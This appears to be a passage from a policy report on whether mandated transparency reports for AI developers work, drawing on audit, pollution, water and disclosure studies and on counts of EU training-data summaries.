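An AI regulator supervises far fewer companies than Gujarat's regulator, which is responsible for about 20,000 factories. The AI regulator's main difficulty would be deciding which results to check. It could check some at random, to keep developers and auditors honest about all of them, and also check those where a false figure would do the most harm.

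### The arithmetic of back-checks

A checker who looks at only a few figures can still catch a company that misreports often. Suppose 5% of the figures in a large set of reports are false, and the checker picks 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the checker finds at least one false figure about 64% of the time.

If *q* is the share of figures that are false and *n* is the number checked, the formula is:

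chance of finding at least one false figure = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Share of figures that are false | 5 checks | 20 checks | 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 29% | 82% | 99.9% | Almost certain |

The rates in the bottom two rows are close to the rates of false reporting in Gujarat's new and old systems. Under the old system, five checks would find at least one false report about 82% of the time. Under the new one, it would take about 33 checks to have the same chance.

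A company that falsifies only one important result is harder to catch. If Larkfield's system card contains 80 safety results and only the hacking score is false, 20 random checks have a one in four chance of including that score. If Larkfield cared only about money, the fine would have to be more than four times what it gained from the false score to deter it.

The formula also assumes that the checker always recognises a false figure. Scores on AI tests vary from one run to the next, so a rerun may not settle whether a figure is false. If a rerun exposes a false figure only half the time, the 64% in the example falls to about 40%. And if Larkfield chooses which 20 results to open to the checker, the formula doesn't apply, because the company can leave out the false one.

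### Smokestacks and safety tests

Pollution readings in Gujarat were quick and cheap to repeat. An air sample typically takes 30 to 45 minutes, and back-checks cost about $180 per factory per year. Auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures, and the law set a limit for each pollutant.

AI safety tests have few of these advantages, since evaluators need special access and have no agreed method. SB 53 also sets no maximum hacking score, so whether a result looks worrying depends on the developer's own threshold.

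Repeating Larkfield's test exactly, with the older model and the ten-minute limit, could even make its system card look more reliable. Gujarat's factories could also influence test conditions, because they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. The back-checkers arrived unannounced. An AI evaluator could likewise avoid telling the developer in advance which version it will test and under what limits.

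Random assignment would also be harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment. A random choice between two or three evaluators might still stop a developer from shopping for a lenient one, but each evaluator would need secure access to models from several competing companies.

Duflo and colleagues also thought their reform would matter less for the largest factories, which use different auditors, mostly nonprofit institutions such as engineering colleges. These institutions may care more about their reputations than about winning business, but the researchers had no data on how accurate the institutions' audits were. METR resembles these institutions more than it resembles the small private firms in the experiment, so AI reviews may start out more reliable than Gujarat's audits did, even though METR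 depends on developers for access.

### People who skip the terms

Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator gave most audit reports only a formal review because it thought they were inaccurate. Checking reports can therefore make them more useful to readers who had good reason to ignore them, but other readers skip a document without knowing whether it is accurate.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that would take about half an hour to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read. In those terms, NameDrop claimed the right to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency,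 and to take their first-born child as payment. Almost all participants (98%) missed these clauses.

People who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms. Length could be an even bigger problem for AI reports. At 400 words per page, Larkfield's 180-page system card would take four to five hours to read at the speed Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch assumed.

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend for simplifying privacy notices, along with warning boxes about the terms that people would least expect. They concluded that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016).

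Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandated disclosure, so readers might have suspected him of finding what he expected. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, he and Chilton guarded against this by circulating a draft of the paper before collecting any data. This made it harder to adjust their methods or argument to fit the results.

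Other researchers are more hopeful about presentation. The British government commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team to run six online experiments on contract terms and privacy policies, and the team cites earlier research suggesting that better presentation can improve comprehension. The two positions are partly compatible, since a person may understand a notice better and still click "accept".

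These findings apply most directly to AB 2013's training-data pages, which legislators expected consumers to use to compare AI systems. Someone who wants a chatbot to write an email has little more reason to read such a page than NameDrop's users had to read its terms. Officials and business customers have more reason to read a report, because doing so may be part of their job and because a hospital chain, for example, may have to deal with the consequences if it misses a serious weakness in a model. They are also short of time and may not read everything, but an experiment on people joining a social network can't show how much they skip.

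### What readers infer from silence

In theory, readers can learn from what a developer leaves out. In a made-up example, five developers have safety grades from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest, and each can publish its true grade or say nothing. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average grade of 3, the developers with grades 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Readers should then realise that the silent developers have grades from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The developer with a 2 then publishes for the same reason, and only the developer with a 1 stays silent.

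If readers treated silence as bad news, the law would hardly need to require disclosure. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this idea in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. Players tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news. Many recipients weren't suspicious enough when they heard nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information had correctly predicted this lack of suspicion.

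Larkfield benefits from the same mistake when it leaves the ten-minute limit out of its system card. A sceptical reader would wonder whether the model does better with more time, but many readers would take the score at face value. This is a reason for laws to list the test conditions developers must publish, so that readers don't have to notice what is missing.

Readers of AI reports also have a harder time knowing when to be sceptical than players in the game, where silence usually meant bad news. A developer might instead omit a detail because it would help attackers or because no law requires it. A regulator or rating body that reads many reports and later learns how the models performed could get better at telling these reasons apart, but a customer who buys one model every few years gets little of that feedback.

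### Model cards and downloads

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a model card in October 2022. These models received 90.5% of all downloads, though this may be because popular models have more careful developers.

Among the cards, 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on the model's limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Just 2% had one on environmental impact, and software had apparently generated most of those. The cards of the 100 most downloaded models were fuller, with 39% covering limitations and 47% covering evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the same site and found that more than 90% included evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why a model produces its output.

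Liang and colleagues tested whether a card affects how many people use a model by adding cards to 42 popular models that had none or only a very short one. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes writing each card, and the cards averaged almost 600 words. The researchers compared each model's downloads in the three weeks before and after the card was added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

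They added the cards in two batches, a week apart, and got different results. Among the 16 models in the later batch, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Among the 26 models in the earlier batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group. They also note that the sample was small, which is probably a better reason for caution about the 29%.

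Even a reliable increase in downloads wouldn't show that people had read about a model's risks. A new card might attract users because it explains how to install the model, and a frank account of the model's limitations should put some users off. If a hospital read a card and decided not to use a model for diagnosis, the card would have been useful, but the number of downloads wouldn't show it. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies that also cover how people use models after downloading them.

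## Before-and-after studies of required reporting in other industries

Legislators want reporting laws to make AI models safer, and one way to test whether they do is to compare companies' behavior before and after they have to publish. The AI laws are too recent for such a study, but economists have done several on American water utilities, factories and power stations. Most found some improvement after reporting began, although there is little sign that the public read the reports.

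These studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much the companies covered by a law changed after it took effect, then subtract the change at similar companies the law didn't cover. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, but not of events that affected only one group at about the same time as the law, so each result depends on how similar the two groups were.

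### Drinking water

In 1996, Congress required water utilities to give their customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. The first reports came out in July 1999 and covered 1998. Utilities with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 customers had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more had to mail it. Utilities with at least 100,000 customers also had to post it online.

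Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that those that had to mail their reports reduced violations by 30% to 44%.

In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2023), Baker, Bennear and Olmstead repeated the analysis with 46,900 utilities across the country. They paired each utility that had to publish with one that had 500 customers or fewer. The paired utilities were in the same region, had the same type of ownership and water source, and had similar records of violations. The study counted only violations that affect health, such as too much of a contaminant or improper water treatment.

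After the law took effect, these violations fell by 0.023 per year at the average utility that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 at the smaller ones. The difference is 0.039, and adjusting for size and for events in each state barely changed it. That is a reduction of about 33% from the publishing utilities' average of 0.119 violations a year. The reduction appeared in the first year and lasted until the data ended in 2001.

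Baker and colleagues compared utilities on either side of the 10,000-customer line and found no significant effect from mailing the report to every home instead of printing it in a newspaper. If customers' reactions had caused the improvement, mailing should have worked better. This comparison suggested an extra reduction from online posting, but a second method suggested a small extra reduction from mailing and none from online posting. The researchers concluded that having to publish at all probably mattered more than how utilities did it.

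Violations had been falling since the mid-1990s, and fastest at the largest utilities, so larger utilities might have improved faster even without the law. The researchers tested this by pretending that the law had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997, and found no effect in any of those years. But when they left out utilities with more than 10,000 customers, their preferred calculation no longer showed an effect. These large utilities, which had to mail their reports, may therefore account for much of the 33%, and mailing may have mattered more than the main comparison suggests.

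Some of the reduction may also have come from utilities choosing their water samples to avoid violations, which researchers had previously caught Massachusetts utilities doing. Baker and colleagues couldn't rule this out because checking nationally would have meant collecting paper records from every utility. Their data also came through state governments, and a government audit found that states correctly reported only about 76% of health violations to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If states missed the same share at every kind of utility, this would mostly make an effect harder to detect, but if they missed more at some kinds than others, the 33% figure could be too high or too low.

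Utilities could have reduced microbe violations by adding more disinfectant, which creates by-products that may cause cancer. The researchers found that by-product violations didn't rise as microbe violations fell. However, by-product violations were rare, and regulators set limits for only one group of by-products at the time.

### Greenhouse gases

A later US programme makes it easier to separate the effect of publishing a figure from the effect of measuring it. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers industrial sites, most of which emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, a year. Sites began measuring their emissions for it in 2010, but the EPA didn't publish any figures until January 2012.

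Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared US facilities with Canadian ones, many of which had been publishing their emissions for years. After the EPA published its emissions figures, emissions at the US facilities fell 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Tomar adjusted for the price of natural gas, since US facilities might have been replacing dirtier fuels with cheap gas from fracking. Canadian facilities made up only about 10% of the sample, so the result depends heavily on how well this small group shows what would have happened in the United States if the EPA had not published the figures.

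The reductions were concentrated in industries that are hard to move, such as cement, so companies probably didn't achieve them mainly by moving production abroad. Emissions per unit of goods also fell by about 7%, which suggests that factories became more efficient rather than just making less. This estimate is less certain, and it depends on a proxy for how much each factory produced.

Tomar's best evidence on why factories responded comes from the delay in publication. In 2012, managers could see how much other factories had emitted in 2010 but not in 2011. Factories that looked inefficient beside local competitors in the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. The 2011 figures didn't predict the cuts. If managers had been acting only on what they knew about their own factories, the more recent figures should have been the better predictor. Tomar concludes that managers were comparing themselves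 with local competitors.

Two other findings fit this explanation. The gap between the highest and lowest emitters in an industry narrowed, and factories whose owners often looked up other companies' financial filings cut emissions by about 7 percentage points more than other factories did. The second finding is weaker evidence, because companies that study their rivals may differ from others in many other ways, and the data matched only about 60% of companies correctly.

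In September 2025, the EPA proposed to end most of the programme. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the programme had "no material impact on improving human health and the environment", according to CBS News' *Trump administration plans to end EPA's greenhouse gas tracking program*. The proposal wasn't final in October 2026, when the EPA postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports to March 2027. *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the delay and a lawsuit against it. If Tomar is right, ending publication would remove something that made factories cleaner.

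### Emissions outside the reports

A company can improve the figures it reports by moving the problem somewhere it doesn't have to report. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, by Yang, Muller and Liang, tests for this among power plants, which Tomar left out. Plants covered by the programme cut their emission rates (carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity) by 7%. But companies that owned both covered and exempt plants appear to have shifted production to the exempt ones, where emission rates rose by 25% to 56%, according to *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) from NBER, the research organisation that circulated the study. NBER says this partly offset the reduction at covered plants, while the later journal version finds no reduction at company level.

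Exempt plants alone seem unlikely to cancel the whole improvement, because each emits so little. In a hypothetical example, a covered plant that emits 1 million tonnes cuts its emissions by 7%, saving 70,000 tonnes. An exempt plant owned by the same company goes from 15,000 tonnes to 22,500, which is still under the threshold, and adds back 7,500. The company would need at least ten such exempt plants to cancel the saving. Some companies may own that many. The company-level estimate may also be less precise, because there are fewer companies than plants.

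A shift like this would also distort the 7% result. If the exempt plants are the comparison group and the law makes them dirtier, the comparison makes the covered plants look better than it should.

*Under Pressure?* (Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, 2022) covers companies' worldwide emissions from 2007 to 2016, which should include any emissions moved abroad or to exempt sites. Companies affected by the programme lowered their carbon intensity, or emissions relative to the size of the business, more than unaffected companies did, but reduced their total emissions less. Both can be true of a growing company. If its sales rise by 20% and its emissions per dollar of sales fall by 10%, its total emissions rise by 8%.

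| Study | What it covers | Compared with | Efficiency | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomar | US factories and other industrial sites | Canadian sites | About 7% better | Down 7.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants and their owners | Exempt plants | 7% better at covered plants | No reduction at company level |
| Bauckloh and colleagues | Companies' emissions worldwide | Unaffected companies | Improved more | Fell less |

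The studies conflict less than they appear to in the last column, because they measured different things. Tomar measured the sites that had to report, while Bauckloh and colleagues also included their owners' other operations, and partly relied on a data company's estimates for companies that hadn't disclosed their emissions. Bauckloh and colleagues also counted from 2010, when the programme began, and Tomar from 2012, when the figures became public. Together, the results suggest that reporting made the covered sites cleaner but may have done little to reduce their owners' total emissions.

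AI laws with compute thresholds could have the same problem. Larkfield might put more of its risky work into models trained with slightly under 10^26 operations, which SB 53 doesn't cover. Its reports would then look better while the risk moved to models it didn't have to publish anything about.

### Whether the reported figures were true

Tomar's data have another weakness, because the factories certified their own reports. The EPA runs electronic checks and questions anything odd, but doesn't require an independent audit. Factories were already sending the EPA their figures privately, but once the public could see them, managers had a new reason to make them look low. Companies also spent more on equipment after publication, which is some evidence of real changes but doesn't show that all of the 7.9% drop was real.

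The same doubt applies to the best-known American disclosure law, the Toxics Release Inventory, which since the late 1980s has required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Reported releases fell sharply, and many writers credited the inventory. Tomar cites research describing how journalists and environmentalists focused on the worst performers, which would have given companies a strong reason to get out of that group.

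But the inventory lets factories estimate their releases, so a factory can get off such a list by changing its formula without releasing any less. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. They found that when factories reported large reductions, the monitors didn't always show similar drops.

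A mismatch between monitor readings and company reports weakens the claim that pollution fell as much as companies reported. It doesn't prove that a particular company lied, because a monitor can also pick up pollution from other sources, including traffic and factories too small to report. Studies of behaviour are more convincing when someone other than the company measures the result, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

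Nursing homes in the United States are a closer comparison. The federal government used to rate their staffing partly on figures the homes reported for a short period around an inspection. When it switched to payroll records, many homes turned out to have fewer staff than they had reported. Some homes may have reported false figures, while others may have reported accurate figures for days when managers had brought in extra staff because they expected an inspector. An AI developer could similarly report an honest test result from a week when its safeguards were unusually strict. Payroll records are harder to manipulate because they cover the whole year and homes keep them for another purpose. The closest equivalents for AI are probably cloud bills and automatic test logs.

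Everyone recognises nutrition labels, but they can still contain many errors. Shen and colleagues report figures from the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling showing that 48% of US food products in a 1994 sample misstated their vitamin A and C content. Officials later stopped the sampling. Shoppers can't taste the difference between 10% and 20% of the recommended vitamin C, so most of these mistakes would have gone unnoticed without testing. Readers of Larkfield's hacking score also can't tell whether it is accurate without testing.

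### Reports with few readers

Records of online behaviour show the same habits seen on NameDrop's sign-up page. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only a tiny fraction of shoppers opened the licence agreement. The study observed ordinary shopping, so nobody could have changed their behaviour to please the researchers.

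Investors have more money at stake than shoppers, but *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) found that the average company's annual report attracted few requests on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website immediately after it was filed. The count would miss some people who get the same information from data services. Low readership is also less worrying here than when shoppers ignore a licence, because a few professional investors can read a report and move the share price for everyone else.

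The main greenhouse-gas database received few page views for such a large programme. It had just over 100,000 between January 2013 and June 2020, or about 16 for each of the roughly 6,200 facilities, though Tomar regards this as frequent use. The EPA also offered a map and spreadsheets, so the true number of readers was higher, and one analyst with a spreadsheet can study every facility at once.

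Manufacturers seem to have cared more about the programme than environmental groups or investors did during the consultation before it started. The EPA received 766 letters about emissions from burning fuel, the largest source, and the vast majority came from manufacturers who thought the requirements excessive. Environmental groups sent seven letters and investors sent none.

### The dispute over mandated disclosure

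These results bear on a long-running debate about whether mandated disclosure works. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), argue that it generally fails. Shen and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that companies give people large amounts of information that most find neither comprehensible nor useful. A clearer document would help little, because the reader still has hundreds of others to deal with.

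Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when readers use the information in decisions they already make, such as choosing where to eat after seeing a hygiene grade in a restaurant window. A company that loses customers as a result notices and improves. Researchers call this loop an "action cycle". The cycle doesn't start if readers have no decision to make or the information arrives too late to affect one.

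The two sides agree that disclosure often fails. Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 disclosure policies and, according to Shen and colleagues, found that disclosure was frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. The two sides differ mainly on whether better design can fix this. The licence study supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider in cases where an ordinary consumer faces a long document and gains little from reading it.

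Baker and colleagues found that the effect of the water reports held steady for four years, even though household customers can't choose another water company and so had no obvious decision to use the information in. Fung, Graham and Weil had expected the effect to weaken over time, partly because utilities gained little from the reports and no citizens' groups were pressing for improvement.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is about readers, and the water study doesn't show that customers understood the reports or made better choices, so it doesn't seem to refute them. But their conclusion is limited, because a law can fail to inform its intended readers and still change how the reporting company behaves. Their criticism applies more to AB 2013, which is meant to help consumers compare AI systems. SB 53 also has other aims, and a system card might serve some of them even if nobody reads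 it.

### How a report that few people read can change a company

Competitors may be the most attentive readers of required reports. Factory managers understand the equipment and know which figures are embarrassing without a journalist's explanation. AI developers have similar expertise. Larkfield's engineers might read in a competitor's system card that the competitor allowed an hour for each hacking exercise, which would make their own ten-minute limit harder to defend inside the company.

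This works only if the figures are comparable. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every factory, but a model's score on a hacking test depends on how the developer ran the test. Comparison could also lead a careful developer to cut its testing to save money, if it found that its rivals were doing half as much.

Companies may also worry about what officials will do with the information. Tomar found that emissions fell about 5% more in states whose senators had supported climate legislation. The EPA could impose fines of up to $37,500 a day for violations such as failing to report or falsifying a report, but it hadn't taken any enforcement action under the programme, so companies seem more likely to have worried about new laws than existing penalties. But a national price on emissions had already become less likely before the figures came out, so companies would have been worrying about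 a fairly distant threat.

The role of investors is less clear. Yang and colleagues found larger improvements at power plants owned by publicly traded companies and took this as a sign of pressure from shareholders. Tomar found no strong evidence of such pressure, and reductions were larger at companies that weren't publicly traded in the industries he studied. The results may differ because power companies attract more attention from investors who care about the climate.

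Preparing a report may also teach managers something about their own company. Baker and colleagues think this learning best explains the water results. Utilities improved by similar amounts in rich and poor counties, and in Democratic and Republican ones, which suggests they weren't responding to pressure from customers or voters. But the researchers had no data on what happened inside the utilities. They also knew only the make-up of each utility's county, which may differ from that of its customers. And a manager in any town might fix a fault to avoid having to tell the neighbours about it, even if few of them would have read the notice.

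The learning explanation also fits the utilities poorly, because they had been reporting violations to the regulator for years before 1998 and so already knew about them. The change in 1998 was that customers could find out too. Similarly, Tomar found no significant reduction in greenhouse-gas emissions when factories started measuring them and reporting them privately to the EPA. Emissions fell only after the figures were published. Tomar had to estimate what factories emitted before 2010, so the study could have missed a small early effect, but neither study gives much support to the idea that measuring and telling a regulator is enough.

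This matters for AI because the laws keep some of the most revealing documents out of public view. Competitors can't compare themselves using California's incident reports, its summaries of risk from internal use or the EU's technical documentation, and developers have less reason to fear embarrassment over them. The effect of these documents therefore depends much more on whether officials read them and respond.

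## Counts of what AI developers file, and studies of who reads it

The most thorough count of developers' filings covers the EU's training-data summaries. By early December 2026, researchers in Dublin had found 80 of them and thought that another 46 models should have one. They gave a C for transparency to most of the summaries they had graded. There is less evidence about who reads the filings, but it suggests that officials notice missing documents and that customers and copyright owners get little from the ones that exist.

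### How the Dublin researchers grade a summary

Providers of general-purpose models must write their summaries using a six-page template from the AI Office. The first part identifies the provider and the model. The second covers the sources of the data, with separate headings for public datasets, private data, material collected from websites, users' data, synthetic data and anything else. In the third, the provider explains how it handled copyright owners' limits on data mining and how it removed illegal content.

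Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into 242 questions. They score each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and give important questions more weight. The averages produce two grades from A+ to F. The transparency grade reflects whether the answers are clear and complete, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find, understand and act on the document. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the research.

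In January 2026, the researchers first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. New models had needed a summary since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce this requirement. Some developers instead published a few sentences elsewhere. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which described its data in general phrases such as "AI-generated synthetic data".

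The researchers did find summaries from four smaller developers, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary of its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. For the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations" on personal information.

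Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can complete the template, rich companies can too. That seems right about the cost, but the small developers may have had less to lose by answering. Bria AI, for example, said it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data.

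Small differences between grades don't mean much. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is a weaker test than having two people score it separately. The overall scores also don't match the plain averages the paper describes. Hugging Face's usefulness scores average about 70% across the sections of its summary, but the paper gives 86%. For SpeakLeash, a Polish project, the average is 83% and the paper gives 71%. Apertus scores far higher than Phi-4 on either calculation.

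### Missing summaries

The Commission could enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, and developers published many more summaries around that date. The AI Accountability Lab reported its results five days later in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It keeps a running list in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| | January 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
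|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries found | 5 | 39 | 80 |
| Summaries graded | 5 | 38 | 64 |
| Models that seemed to need a summary but had none | Not counted | 20 | 46 |

ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four providers had published a summary by March, all for small or open-source models. By December, all six large developers in the January search had published at least one. Approaching enforcement probably explains most of the change, though the researchers had also been drawing press attention to the missing summaries.

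In August, the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published summaries. Four IBM models are on the December list of missing summaries, and no summary was found for any IBM model.

The missing summaries made up 34% of the lab's total in August and 37% in December, so developers don't appear to have caught up. But the lab was also changing how it counted. It said in August that it aimed in future to treat related models separately, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, for which OpenAI had published a summary, and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it had not.

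Some of the 46 cases may be disagreements about which models a summary covers. Google accounts for 14 of them, and it has used one document for a whole family of models. The European Commission allows different models to share a summary in some circumstances. But the list of missing summaries may be too short, because it includes no models from Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi or Huawei. Microsoft alone published 20 of the 80 summaries, so fewer than 80 developers have published one.

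A developer may also have no summary because it doesn't need one yet. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish one for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and the lab left these models out of its August count.

The transition period can also leave gaps in the summaries of newer models. Hugging Face adapted its SmolLM3 model from an earlier one and gave no details of the earlier model's data. The researchers weren't sure whether the law required those details, so they didn't mark the summary down. If a company modifies another developer's model and so becomes the provider of the new version, it only has to describe the data it used for the modification. Until August 2027, a summary may cover a small amount of recent training in full but include nothing about the original model.

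### Vague summaries

By December, the lab had given these grades:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Every graded summary from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got a D+ for usefulness. The lab's August assessment shows which parts of the template developers had answered poorly:

- **Public datasets.** Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, but not which version. Common Crawl issues new versions over time, so a reader can't look up which pages the developer had.
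- **Websites.** The template asks which sites the developer collected data from with its own crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. The lab found that no developer had named them.
- **Crawlers.** Some developers, including Mistral, didn't give their crawlers' names. A website's owner needs the name to block a crawler.
- **Illegal content.** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing images of child sexual abuse.
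- **Synthetic data.** Developers often gave unclear answers, although the template has specific fields for this.

The template itself permits some of this vagueness. Open Future, which had proposed its own version, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office accepts broad ranges for the size and make-up of datasets, where the group had wanted exact figures. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that companies weren't sure what was covered by a key requirement to list the "top 10 percent".

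A C from the lab therefore doesn't mean that a developer broke the law. The lab also marks optional questions as if they were compulsory, to reward developers that go beyond the minimum. A developer could lose marks for leaving out optional information, though failing to name any websites is harder to defend.

### False summaries

A false summary can score well because the lab's researchers grade the published document and can't compare it with the training data, even though their criteria include correctness.

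The lab's scoring method can reward a false answer. Suppose Larkfield reports that it trained on synthetic data but answers only half of the follow-up questions. If the questions have equal weight, it gets about half marks for that part. If it falsely says it used no synthetic data, the lab leaves out the follow-up questions because they no longer apply, and Larkfield can get full marks. The lab has little choice, because otherwise it would penalise honest developers for leaving irrelevant questions blank.

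Therefore, none of the lab's figures is an estimate of how many summaries are false. A regulator with access to a developer's records could estimate this by checking a random sample of answers.

### What developers have posted in California

AB 2013 has no template, so developers chose their own format and level of detail. Shen and colleagues compared what three of them posted when the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI posted a short document that listed broad types of source, such as public data and data from partners and users. Google covered its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief statement. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues thought none of the three documents was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

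Google acknowledged that some of its datasets include personal information, but wrote only that they "may include" copyrighted material. That wording is safer for Google than a denial, but an author can learn almost nothing from it. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with food labels in the United States. After companies were required to declare sesame, more products listed it, because a company was less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little.

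An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data, but legislators responded to lobbying by requiring only "a high-level summary", which made vague answers easier. OpenAI's and Google's statements may therefore be close to what AB 2013 requires, although the law also lists specific items that a developer can't cover just by naming types of sources.

xAI sued in federal court to block the law. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, and forces it to speak, contrary to the First. It also argued that the information would help its competitors much more than consumers. This fits the evidence from other industries that competitors can be the keenest readers of a report, though for xAI it was a reason to have no report. xAI has since published EU summaries for two of its models, and the Dublin lab gave both a C or C+ for transparency.

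Nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of the transparency reports required by SB 53 has been published, because developers don't have to reveal which models took more than 10^26 operations to train. A researcher could still check the published reports against the law's list of required contents, as the lab did with the EU template. This would find missing sections, but it wouldn't distinguish a one-line summary of a risk assessment from a full account of the tests unless the researcher also graded the detail. It also wouldn't show whether a reported score was false.

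### Regulators

In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the office. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. The office sent a second set, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, to developers including some of the most advanced.

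The Commission didn't name the companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, but it describes the requests to the 30 companies as being about safety. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance published their summaries at some point after the lab's August count. The requests may have prompted them to publish, but outsiders can't tell without the list of recipients.

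These requests show that officials check whether a document exists. The AI Office will also verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

Public information about the office's staff is poor. The encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office* lists 60 employees in 2024 and a projection of more than 140. They have to enforce much more than the rules on summaries. Checking all 80 summaries by the Dublin lab's method could take up to 19,360 judgements (80 × 242). The Commission also expects developers that keep training a model on new data to update its summary at least every six months. The office could work faster by checking only the most important questions, such as which websites a developer copied.

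A signatory of the Code of Practice sets out the risks of an advanced model in a Model Report, and the people who read it need to understand safety tests. The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These experts could notice that Larkfield had given its model only ten minutes for each hacking exercise, if the report stated the limit and someone asked them to read it.

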